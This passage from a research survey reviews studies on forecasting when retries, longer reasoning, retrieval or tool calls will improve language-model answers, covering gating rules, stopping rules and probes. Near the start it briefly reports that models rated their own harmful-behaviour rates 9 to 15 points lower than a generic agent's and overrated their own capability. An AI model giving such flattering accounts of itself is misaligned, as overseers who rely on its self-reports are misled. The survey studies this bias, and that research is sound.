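Models scored 0.04 on average when predicting their own behaviour from only a description of the situation. When also given their measured rates in other situations, they scored 0.19, but an outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) scored 0.28 with the same record. Part of the analyst's advantage may come from greater general skill, since half of the twelve model versions tested were small or mid-sized. But the models also did no better with their own records than with another model's.

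Models were no more accurate when predicting their own behaviour than when predicting that of capable AI agents in general. When shown the exact test questions, they scored 0.24 on predictions about themselves and 0.28 on predictions about agents in general. They also judged themselves more favourably, putting their rates of harmful behaviour 9 to 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's and giving themselves higher scores on a capability test.

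A similar bias might contribute to overconfidence about tasks, but it can't fully explain it. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, by 19 points. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

Blandfort and Pawar studied behaviour in general, not whether a retry would succeed, so their results may not apply to retries. Their capability test comes closest to forecasting success. On that test, models' predictions of their own scores correlated at 0.43 with their actual scores, while the average scores of other models correlated at 0.83. Models largely score poorly on the same subjects, so a model's knowledge of itself can add little to a forecast based on other models' scores.

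In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because Llama3-70B answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about the same. When the models could see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because it had learned more of the correct answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found no advantage for self-prediction when it trained two small models on the same records of behaviour.

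Such tests could miss real self-knowledge because models tend to get the same questions right. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct, using either its own internal activity or another model's. In their main tests, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, both kinds of probe worked about equally well on most full question sets. When they looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, using the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none on maths.

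Models store different facts, so it makes sense that the advantage appeared on factual questions. But this self-knowledge may not help much in deciding when to retry. A model that lacks a fact is unlikely to produce it on another attempt, so looking it up or asking a stronger model would be a better choice.

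## Predicting the gain rather than the failure

Even a perfect forecast of failure covers only half of the decision to try again. The other half is how likely the next attempt is to succeed. On a single task, the gain from a further attempt is:

gain = P(right after the further attempt) − P(right now)

Failure risk, 1 − P(right now), is the upper limit on the gain. If an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, another attempt can raise its chance of being right by at most 30 percentage points. The gain can be smaller, and it is negative if the attempt is more likely to break the answer than to repair it.

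Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 tasks wrong, and another attempt would fix 15 of them. Each attempt costs $1 and each fix is worth $2. With a perfect failure detector, the model retries all 40 tasks, spending $40 to gain $30. It loses $10, which is worse than never retrying. With a perfect gain forecaster, the model retries only the 15 tasks it would fix, spending $15 to gain $30, for a profit of $15.

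AUROC can hide this problem. The perfect failure detector ranks the 15 repairable tasks above the 60 already correct ones and level with the 25 unrepairable ones. This gives it an AUROC of 0.85 for predicting repairs, even though it can't distinguish repairable errors from unrepairable ones. Its precision is only 38%, and under these assumptions, another attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of a repair is above 50%.

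The net gain of 15 also depends on being able to recognise the repairable errors in advance. If every wrong answer had the same 37.5% chance of repair, even the best forecaster could do no better than to keep every answer.

### One confidence score, four targets

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Argonne National Laboratory tested the distinction in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*. They ran GPT-OSS-120B on 4,181 competition maths problems, with four procedures on each. Answering directly used the fewest tokens, 18,200 on average, and solved 56.3% of a held-out test set of 423 problems. Repeated self-correction used 47,600 tokens and solved 78.5%. A team of three copies of the model, acting as planner, executor and reviewer, used 401,900 tokens and solved 84.9%. A group discussion among several copies used 622,100 tokens and solved 88.9%.

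After each direct answer, the researchers showed the model the problem and its own final answer, without the reasoning, and had it estimate the chance that the answer was right. They then checked how well this single score predicted four outcomes on the 4,151 problems with a usable estimate. The last column of the table, calculated from the shares, gives the AUPRC of a hypothetical perfect failure detector, which ranks every wrong answer above every right one but can't distinguish among the wrong ones.

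| Outcome to predict | Share of problems | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC of a perfect failure detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The direct answer is wrong | 43.4% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| It is wrong and at least one other procedure is right | 36.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| The two cheapest procedures fail and the team succeeds | 8.8% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Only the group discussion succeeds | 4.2% | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

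AUPRC fell from 0.90 to 0.10 in large part because the last two outcomes are rare. On all four targets, it was roughly twice its chance level (the share of problems shown in the table). AUROC fell much less.

Better failure detection would hardly help predict the last two targets. The perfect detector scores only 0.20 and 0.10 on them, because most problems with a wrong direct answer either need only self-correction or can't be solved by any procedure. At a precision of 17%, about five in six runs of the three-copy team would achieve nothing that a procedure using fewer tokens couldn't, and each additional solved problem would take roughly 2.4 million tokens.

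The model's estimates before it answered show the same difficulty. A low estimate was a good reason to try another procedure, but it didn't indicate which one. When the model estimated its chance of success at 80% or more, the direct answer was right 97% of the time. On the 104 problems with an estimate between 20% and 40%, the direct answer solved 22%, and self-correction was the cheapest procedure to succeed on 40%. The team was the cheapest on 12.5% and the discussion on 11.5%, and nothing worked on 13.5%.

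Yang and colleagues also built a simple gate from these earlier estimates. It kept the direct answer if the model had estimated at least a 70% chance of success, and otherwise used self-correction. The gate solved 78.0% of the test problems with 45,000 tokens per problem. Letting the model choose among the procedures itself did much worse, solving 73.8% with 71,300 tokens. Using self-correction on every problem solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens, so the gate used about 5% fewer tokens than that but solved two fewer problems.

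The gate could not have gained much accuracy, because self-correction made so few correct answers wrong. Of the 238 test problems that the direct answer solved, self-correction lost a net three at most. Even a perfect choice between the direct answer and self-correction would have solved only 79.2%. An oracle that chose a successful procedure whenever there was one solved 92.4%, and nearly all of its 14-point lead came from problems that needed the team or the discussion.

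That lead probably overstates what a forecaster could achieve. Each procedure ran once per problem, and the oracle's choices were based on the results. If four procedures each had an independent 50% chance of solving a problem, at least one would succeed 94% of the time, but any one chosen beforehand would succeed only 50% of the time.

Asking the model directly for the gain didn't solve the problem either. The researchers had it estimate each procedure's chance of success, then weighed the estimates against the compute each procedure required. The resulting rule solved as many problems as the gate but used 52,900 tokens. It chose a procedure that used more compute than necessary on 61.5% of problems, compared with 42.1% for the gate.

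On other tests, even the failure forecast was sometimes poor. GPT-OSS-120B predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.58 and 0.61 on two versions of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice biology questions. The AUPRC on the first version was still 0.90, about the same as on the maths problems, because 82% of the direct answers were wrong. Google's Gemma 4 31B was an exception to the general pattern on one version, where it predicted success by discussion alone with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.73 for failure.

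### Gates against two fixed rules

A gate has to beat two rules that need no forecast: keeping every initial answer and revising every one. Zhang made both comparisons for 29 open models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

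The net changes in accuracy again combined repaired answers with newly broken ones. Llama-3.1-70B repaired 122 answers on BoolQ but broke 159, so it lost 1.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K by repairing 381 answers, but it also broke 44, or 19% of those that had been right. Its initial accuracy of 17.4% is suspiciously low, since the older Llama3-8B started at 71% on the same problems in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. Zhang's set-ups varied between models, and at least one limited answers to 256 tokens, so some of the 381 repairs may have completed cut-off answers rather than corrected wrong reasoning.

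The gain also depends on how the request to revise is worded. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same initial BoolQ answers, ranging from strongly favouring the old answer to strongly favouring a change. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check, and to change the answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it, lowered it the least. Instructions that pushed for changes fixed more wrong answers but introduced even more new errors. A gate tuned for one instruction may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model and answers.

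Zhang's gates were small classifiers that used the confidence, length and format of the initial answer to predict whether revision would help or harm. The table shows accuracy in six cases.

| Model and test | Keep every answer | Revise every answer | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, BoolQ | 82.5% | 84.1% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
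| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 10.2% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The strongest evidence for gating comes from Qwen2.5-7B. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, but the gate allowed enough repairs and blocked enough harmful revisions to raise it by 5.2. With Llama-3.1-8B, gated revision scored 26 points above the initial answers, but all but 0.6 of those points came from revision itself rather than the gate. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, revising every answer raised accuracy by almost 28 points, while gated revision left it at its initial level.

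The gate beat both fixed rules in 29 of the 78 combinations with a working gate. Nineteen of these were on BoolQ, where revision usually did harm, so a gate had more harm to prevent. The median margin over the better fixed rule in those 29 was only 0.4 points.

Even these margins are uncertain, and Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory. For some gates, the surviving records don't show that the examples used for tuning were separate from those used for scoring, and earlier versions of the training program chose their thresholds on the validation data. Both problems would tend to inflate a gate's score, so they cast more doubt on the small wins than on the large missed gains. The experiments also weighted a repair and a new error equally and ignored the amount of computation used. A user who cared about token use might still prefer a gate that only matched the better fixed rule.

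### Stopping or continuing a line of reasoning

A reasoning model faces the same choice before it has given any answer, when it can either answer now or keep thinking. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) defines the *commitment* as the chance that an immediate answer would be right, and the *verdict* as the chance that the eventual answer will be right. The gain from continuing is the verdict minus the commitment.

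Suppose two chains of reasoning each have a 50% chance of reaching the correct answer if the model continues. If the model stopped now, the first chain would give the correct answer 75% of the time and the second 25%. Continuing would therefore lower accuracy by 25 percentage points on the first chain and raise it by 25 on the second, but a forecast of final success would be 50% for both.

Tracking a forecast of whether the model's final answer will be right doesn't show whether continuing will help. An accurate forecast already allows for the chance that the model will abandon a right answer, so on average its next value equals its current one (in mathematical terms, it is a martingale). The forecast can stay level while the chance that the current answer is right steadily falls towards it, so a steady forecast is no evidence that continuing is harmless.

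To measure the harm, the researchers took 379 points at which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, working on MATH problems, would have given a right answer if stopped. They chose the points without looking at how the original chains ended and ran four new continuations from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). Since continuing from a right answer can't raise accuracy, this figure measures only the harm from continuing, not the overall gain. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the right answer. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. Continuations from 12 points whose original chains had ended wrong kept the right answer 48% of the time, compared with 98% for the rest.

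In another experiment, the researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning at 90 of these points, saying that the model had made an error and presenting a wrong answer as correct. The model was then right only 32% of the time if it answered immediately, but 94% of the time if it kept reasoning. A forecast of final success would barely have changed, but the gain from continuing rose from slightly negative to about 61 percentage points.

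Averages over many chains can mislead in a different way. Studies often plot accuracy against the amount of reasoning, counting only the chains still running at each point. Suppose three of four chains have the right answer, and two of those three finish. One right and one wrong chain are still running, so the plotted accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. The same selection lowers the success rate of later retries.

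Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing the same chains at the start and end of each 512-token interval. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among surviving chains fell by 8.3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 4.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter version. Answers within continuing chains improved by 8.5 and 20.0 points, but the loss of finished chains, most of which had right answers, lowered the averages by 16.8 and 24.4 points. The pattern recurred in six models and on a harder set of problems, though the improvement was within the margin of error in a run with a 16,384-token limit. A developer who used the falling average to predict the gain from continuing would have stopped chains that were still improving.

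The main benefit of stopping early is saved computation, since even perfect stopping would add little accuracy in these models. An oracle that stopped each chain at its best point raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the smaller model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the larger, while using 39% fewer tokens. None of the practical stopping rules tested, including one trained to detect worsening answers, both raised accuracy and used fewer tokens. The experiments covered only maths and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

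### Retrieval and tool calls

New information can repair errors that more thinking can't, but its value depends on what it turns out to contain. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) tested models on questions that required several linked facts. Each model gave an answer and a confidence rating before retrieval and again after each of three batches of passages. Every model got the same batches, which mixed useful and irrelevant passages. Chhikara could replay different gates (rules for when to retrieve) on the same stored answers, so any difference in results came from the gate alone.

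The table shows how often each model was right on HotpotQA after a fixed number of batches.

| Model | No retrieval | One batch | Two batches | Three batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 4 | 39.1% | 66.6% | 66.4% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51.6% | 78.2% | 77.1% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 43.8% | 71.1% | 70.4% | 87.5% |

Mistral's average failure risk was almost the same after one batch as after two, with about a third of the answers wrong each time. But the second batch changed accuracy by −0.2 points, while the third raised it by 16.6. A system that forecasts only the next batch's gain could correctly predict no gain from the second, stop after the first, and miss the large gain from the third.

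The gates used confidence alone, giving an answer once it reached 70% and otherwise retrieving another batch. If confidence was still too low after three batches, they gave no answer or marked the question for escalation. Chhikara compared the models' raw ratings with ratings calibrated on separate questions. With calibration, the answers the gates gave were 16 to 41 points more accurate across all six combinations of model and dataset. But the share of all questions answered correctly rose by 4 to 15 points on HotpotQA and fell by 3 to 17 points on a harder dataset, MuSiQue.

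Mistral on MuSiQue was the extreme case. With calibrated confidence, it used almost all the available retrievals (2.92 per question) but then answered only 7% of the questions. It got 3.3% of all questions right, whereas answering every question after three batches would have got 54.9% right. This happened partly because Chhikara had calibrated the ratings on answers given before any retrieval. After three batches, the adjusted ratings were less accurate than the raw ones for all three models.

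Better calibration would not have fixed the choice of when to retrieve, because even a calibrated rating estimates whether the current answer is right, not whether the next batch of passages will help. Across all models, a new batch changed 17.7% of answers from wrong to right and 3.6% from right to wrong, so retrieval helped on average. Chhikara did not measure how well confidence predicted which of those batches would help. The fixed batches included passages known to support the answer, so a real search engine would probably help less often.

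In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how useful individual tool calls were. They had seven models answer questions with a tool, without it, and when free to choose whether to use it. A model *needs* a tool on a question if it does poorly without the tool, and the tool's *utility* is the model's score with it minus the score without it. Need therefore corresponds to failure risk, and utility to gain.

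One task was to describe people, products and other things mentioned in real chat logs, with a web search available. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 for factual accuracy without searching and 0.86 when it searched every time. Averaged over all the questions, search added 0.09 through the answers it improved and took away 0.08 through the answers it made worse. Picking the better of the two answers to each question would therefore have scored 0.94. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself, it searched on 32% of questions and scored 0.85, the same as without searching. Some of the possible gain must be luck, because the model's answers varied from run to run and picking the better one afterwards benefits from that variation.

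GPT-OSS-120B's results show the difference between need and utility. Without search, it answered 350 of the 500 questions poorly or only moderately well, and search improved 44% of those answers. On the 150 questions it answered well alone, search made 32% of the answers worse. Searching only when a perfect forecast predicted need would have avoided that harm, but many of the searches would still have changed nothing.

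Wu and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the internal activity of the six open models. Classifiers trained to predict need were usually more accurate than the models' own statements about whether they needed help. With searches allowed on 40% of questions, using these classifiers to choose which questions got a search raised Gemma3-27B's score from 0.67 to 0.71. The baseline was easy to beat, because it took the models' own choices in order until the budget ran out. Classifiers trained to predict utility were less reliable and gave only small, inconsistent improvements. The researchers' explanation is that need depends only on the model and the task, while utility also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

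Having a model use a tool on the problems it seems likely to fail can make its results worse. When Mistral 3.1 24B chose when to use a calculator on a set of maths problems with large numbers, it used one on 5% of them and solved 51% of the whole set. When the need classifier chose, the model used the calculator on 43% of the problems and solved only 43% of the set.

### What counts as a gain

A forecaster can also fail because it learned to predict the wrong kind of gain. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (Ogunade, 2026) studied escalation from a small language classifier to a larger one for judging whether one sentence follows from another in African languages. It measured gain both as the increase in the probability assigned to the right label and as whether escalation changed a wrong label to a right one or a right label to a wrong one. The correlation between the two measures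 was only 0.655.

The difference between a change in probability and a change in correctness matters because raising the probability of the right label from 5% to 30% may leave the answer wrong, while raising it from 45% to 55% may fix it. Within each language, the small model's confidence had almost no relation to the change in probability but was the best single predictor of the change in correctness. A statistic describing the spread of the model's internal activity showed the opposite pattern. Ogunade had first trained a gate on changes in probability but scored it on correct answers. Retraining it on changes in correctness raised accuracy from 52.4% to 53.5% when the gate could use 60% of the computing budget.

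None of the gates beat sending every example to the larger model, which gave 57.7%. An oracle with the same 60% budget reached 68.8%, partly because it avoided cases where the larger model was wrong and the smaller one was right. These were small classifiers rather than chat models, but any gate meant to produce more right answers has to learn from answers that change from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

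## Training models to forecast what more computation will buy

A forecast of gain needs a rule that turns it into a decision. For fresh attempts, the economist Martin Weitzman found the best rule in the late 1970s, using a puzzle called Pandora's box. Each box holds a prize of unknown size and costs a fixed amount to open, and the player can stop at any time and keep the best prize found so far. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply the puzzle to language models, where opening a box means generating another answer. If v is the score of the next answer, m the best score so far and c the cost of an answer, the rule is:

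continue while the average of max(v − m, 0) is greater than c

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the best answer so far scores 0.7. The next answer has a 30% chance of beating it. If it does, it will score 0.15 higher on average. The expected improvement is therefore 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, so another answer is worth generating only if that gain outweighs the computation required.

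If each answer carries a penalty of 0.02, the rule is to stop at the first score of 0.8 or more. This takes five answers on average and yields an average score of 0.9, or 0.8 after penalties. The best fixed number of answers is six, which yields only 0.74 after penalties, because it means continuing after an early success and stopping too soon after a run of poor answers. The rule only requires comparing the penalty with the expected improvement from the next answer. The best score can only rise, which shrinks the expected improvement from later answers, so if one more answer isn't worth the penalty, several more aren't either.

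For answers that are either right or wrong, the expected improvement is the chance that the next attempt succeeds. In the earlier Beta example, this chance was 20% at first and fell to 10%, 6.7% and 5% after successive failures. If each attempt uses resources worth 6% of the value of a success, the rule allows three attempts.

The rule assumes that each answer's score can be observed. A test suite or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) can provide that score, but a model working alone has only an estimate, and the highest of several estimates is likely to be too high. The classic rule also requires knowing how scores are distributed. Kalayci and colleagues instead use a deliberately optimistic estimate of the stopping threshold and update it after each answer. On two sets of chat prompts, their method achieved the same reward as generating a fixed number of answers, while generating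 15 to 35% fewer. Success was defined by the reward model, so the result doesn't show that people would like the answers equally well.

### Asking whether a restart would do better

Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024), in *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, trained a model to directly forecast the benefit of a restart. They had Llama 3.1 8B write pairs of answers to 50,000 real prompts from users of a chatbot site, and an existing reward model scored each answer. Pairs with scores within 0.01 of each other counted as ties, about 40% of the total. Otherwise, the higher-scoring answer won.

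Llama was trained to respond to the question "Would you do better if you started over?" after each answer. The correct reply was "No" if the answer had won or tied and "Yes" if it had lost. The training data also included copies of the answers cut off at random points, so that the model learned to make the forecast before an answer was complete. To make a forecast, the model generates a single token, and the probability of "No" relative to "Yes" estimates the chance that a new answer would not be clearly better.

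Because a tie counts as "No", the model has to predict whether another attempt would help, rather than whether the current answer is bad. If a question is beyond the model, a bad answer will usually tie with the next one, so the correct reply is "No", whereas a failure detector would flag the answer for a retry. Manvi and colleagues also used the original reward model's scores to decide when to generate another answer, but this did little better than choosing at random. The scores distinguished good answers from bad ones, but didn't predict whether Llama could improve on them.

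On GSM8K, generating 16 answers and choosing one by the forecast raised accuracy from 84.2% to 91.0%. In the adaptive version, Llama wrote one answer, then generated more until one reached a set forecast or it had written 16. With a threshold of 92%, it used 1.2 answers on average and reached 89.2%, or 74% of the full improvement. With a threshold of 98%, it used 3.7 answers and got 97% of the improvement. Some of the gain at the 92% threshold may come from the sampling schedule rather than the forecast. The method wrote the first answer without random sampling and added randomness in later ones, which helped most at low thresholds.

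The forecasts also worked partway through an answer. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests with GPT-4's, Llama won 21.2% of comparisons when it wrote one answer and 33.8% with the best of 16. When the researchers dropped the 12 least promising of the 16 answers after 128 tokens, Llama still won 33.2% and used 56% fewer tokens.

### Predicting the benefit from the question alone

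Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, forecast the benefit of extra samples before the model has written anything. Suppose each sample has a chance p of being right and a checker recognises right answers. Sample number j helps only if it succeeds and all earlier ones failed, so:

benefit of sample j = p × (1 − p)^(j − 1)

For a question with p = 50%, the first four samples add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. For one with p = 10%, the first adds only 0.1, but the fourth still adds 0.073. A system with a limited number of samples should give each one to the question where it adds the most. The first three would go to the easier question and the next five to the harder one.

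To train the predictor, Damani and colleagues generated 128 answers to each of 15,000 maths problems and 100 programs for each of 10,000 coding problems. The predictor learned to estimate the language model's success rate on each problem from the model's internal activity after it read the problem or, for maths, from a lightly retrained copy of the model. When the budget averaged at least eight samples per maths problem, using these forecasts to decide how many samples each problem received matched the success rate of an equal split with 25 to 50% fewer samples. On chat prompts, the reduction was at most 10%. The maths results assume a checker that always recognises a correct answer, because a problem counted as solved if any sample was right.

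On coding problems, allocating a large budget by forecast did worse than dividing it equally. The model never solved about half of the problems, and if the predictor gave one of these a 1% chance, the system could waste many samples on it. At p = 1%, each sample seems to add almost 0.01 to the chance of success, however many have failed. At p = 30%, the benefit of another sample falls below that by the eleventh, so the system turns to the impossible problems. Grouping problems with similar forecasts and giving each group a common budget fixed this, because the nearly impossible problems then shared a group with the impossible ones.

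The paper's example of a request that deserves no samples is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* after a computer had checked every step. A forecast that more samples won't help therefore applies to a particular model, not to the question itself.

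### Forecasts for longer reasoning

A reasoning model can also use more computation by thinking longer within a single attempt. *Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) forecasts the reward as a function of the number of further reasoning tokens. A small add-on reads the internal activity of an unchanged Qwen3 model as it works on a problem. The add-on makes a forecast for each length from 0 to 8,192 more tokens, in steps of 512. Each forecast is a Beta distribution whose average is the expected chance of a right answer.

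To create the training targets, the researchers had the model reason about maths problems, stopped the reasoning at regular intervals and made the model answer immediately from each stopping point. The success rates at later points were the targets for forecasts made at earlier ones. The forecasts therefore cover both the chance of being right now (0 more tokens) and the chance after further reasoning, and the gain is the difference between them.

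The stopping rule is a version of Weitzman's. If R is the best reward so far and F(t) is the forecast for t more tokens, the model continues if, for some t:

F(t) × (1 − R) > cost of t tokens

Suppose the current answer has a 40% chance of being right and the forecast after more reasoning is 60%. The left-hand side is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This assumes the system can check whether the new answer is right and return to the old one if it isn't. If the new answer always replaces the old one, the gain is only 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. With a penalty of 0.25 for the extra computation, the rule would continue when it should stop, because 0.36 exceeds the penalty but the actual gain doesn't.

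On four sets of maths problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with Re-FORC matched the accuracy of fixed cut-offs with 26% less computation. It used 21% less than a method that stopped when the model's confidence dropped. When Re-FORC could also choose among three sizes of Qwen3, the highest accuracy was 1.7 points above that of the largest model alone. Zabounidis and colleagues report that the forecasts were sometimes too optimistic, so the system kept sampling when it should have stopped.

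*Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for predicting the final reward and the remaining length together. The method, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *ZIP-RC*, adds no component to the model. At every step, a language model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, including some reserved tokens that it never writes. ZIP-RC arranges the reserved tokens' scores in a grid, with final reward along one side and remaining length along the other, and converts them into probabilities. It leaves these scores out when the model picks the next token.

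The model was trained on about 100,000 of its own solutions to maths problems, each labelled right or wrong. At each token, it had to predict the grid cell that matched the solution's final reward, as estimated by a learned verifier, and the number of tokens remaining. A penalty kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged.

Predicting a whole distribution matters because the value of another attempt depends on how much the rewards vary. If every attempt at a question would get a reward of 0.5, a second attempt adds nothing. If half would get 0.9 and half 0.1, the average is also 0.5, but the better of two attempts averages 0.7. Predicting length matters because a promising attempt that needs another 20,000 tokens may be worth less than a slightly weaker one that is nearly finished. ZIP-RC regularly recalculates which attempts to continue and whether to start new ones, weighing the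 expected best reward against computation and waiting time.

The table compares ZIP-RC with majority voting and with a simpler rule that drops any attempt whose forecast reward falls below 0.4. AIME 2024 is a competition with 30 hard problems, and the combined set adds three larger, easier tests.

| Model | Test | Majority vote | Dropping low forecasts | ZIP-RC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 53.1% | 43.3% | 65.8% |
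| Qwen3-1.7B | Combined | 91.0% | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| LFM2-1.2B | AIME 2024 | 49.6% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| LFM2-1.2B | Combined | 83.8% | 85.8% | 86.0% |
| LFM2-350M | AIME 2024 | 26.9% | 21.7% | 38.8% |
| LFM2-350M | Combined | 68.8% | 67.8% | 74.1% |

For two of the three models, dropping attempts with low forecasts did worse than a majority vote, although it used less computation. A low forecast is a poor reason to drop an attempt if a new attempt would do no better.

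ZIP-RC scored similar to or lower than majority voting on a combined measure of computation and waiting time, where lower is better, but the measure gave waiting time nine times the weight of computation. ZIP-RC could run up to eight attempts in parallel, against three for the vote, so the two methods may have generated different numbers of tokens. ZIP-RC also beat majority voting in a separate comparison that counted only computation. Part of its lead comes from choosing better among finished answers. With Qwen3-1.7B on AIME, using a trained self-evaluation only to weight the votes of three finished answers gave 59.4% accuracy, about halfway between majority voting and ZIP-RC.

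The forecasts were rough at the start of an attempt. The researchers ran Qwen3-1.7B 256 times on each problem and compared the actual spread of rewards and lengths with the predicted spread. The average distance between the two was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. By the end of an attempt, the forecast classified 88% of answers correctly and caught 82% of the wrong ones. A version that trained only the model's output layer caught 12% of the wrong answers.

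### What a model's internal activity reveals

Predicting whether an answer is correct can also save computation, even though it doesn't measure the gain from more computation. Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and work the problem again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of six open models at these words and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge each intermediate answer. They then trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether the answer it had just reached was right. The probes' AUROCs were mostly above 0.7, and above 0.9 for one large model on competition maths.

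On MATH, one 8-billion-parameter model scored 88.6% when it reasoned to the end. Stopping at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right lowered the score to 88.2% and used 24% fewer tokens. A 90% threshold kept the full accuracy with 19% fewer tokens. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was up to 5 points less accurate than using the probe, for the same number of tokens.

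A correctness probe works here because more thinking can raise the chance of a correct answer by at most the current chance of error, so stopping at a highly rated answer is fairly safe. A low rating doesn't indicate whether more thinking will help, because the model may be about to find the answer or may never find it. The rule keeps the model thinking in both cases, so it saves tokens on problems the model has solved but not on those it will never solve.

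Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (February 2026), placed their probes at the end of the prompt, before the model generated any tokens. These probes also predict correctness under a particular setting, such as one answer or a majority vote of five. They became less accurate as the model reasoned more. On maths, GPT-OSS-20B's success rate rose from 86.6% at low reasoning effort to 92.0% at high effort, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was still present in a form that a simple probe couldn't extract.

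Probes predicted how hard people find a problem (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than how often the model solves it (0.40 to 0.64). GPT-OSS-20B also reasoned longer on problems that people find harder, even those it solved reliably, so it seems to use extra tokens where they aren't needed.

Comparing forecasts of correctness can help predict the gain from more computation. If one probe estimates that a small model has a 60% chance of solving a problem and another estimates 90% for a large model, the expected gain from switching to the large model is 30 percentage points. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes this way to choose a model for each problem. On MATH, their method matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

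### Rewarding an agent for accurate forecasts

Agents take many steps before anyone knows whether they have succeeded, which makes a forecast valuable but also harder to train. In October 2026, Hathidara tried using the final outcome to train the confidence that an agent states at each step. The agent made six attempts at each task, and every step of an attempt received the outcome Y as its label, 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a stated confidence c, the reward was:

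reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

The agent therefore earns the most on average by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average, and stating 50% earns 0.75. The stated confidence is scored against whether the current attempt succeeds, so it measures the risk of failure and not the gain from starting again.

In AlfWorld, the four versions of the training reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement only required lower confidence at every step. The untrained agent's confidence averaged 48%, but only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts ran much longer.

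The same imbalance distorts AUROC. Successful attempts end early, so most late steps come from failures. A baseline that used only the step number, rating later steps as less likely to belong to a success, matched or beat every trained version when all steps were included. In recordings from three environments, step number and output length together gave AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86, while trained confidence gave 0.68 to 0.85.

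Looking only at the first steps removes this advantage. Over the first three steps, the step-number baseline fell to 0.50, while training raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. At the first step alone, training raised the AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, while a control trained with rewards only for correct format stayed at 0.57. At the first step, the agent has chosen an action but hasn't seen its effect, and all attempts at a task start from the same situation. In AlfWorld, the first-step forecasts ranked tasks but not attempts at the same task.

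In TextWorld, training raised the within-task AUROC at the first step by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.43). The first action in that game may reveal more about the rest of the attempt, although Hathidara's study doesn't establish the cause.

The practical benefit in AlfWorld was limited. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after. But if the agent had attempted only the half of the tasks it was most confident about, its success rate would have been no better than before training.

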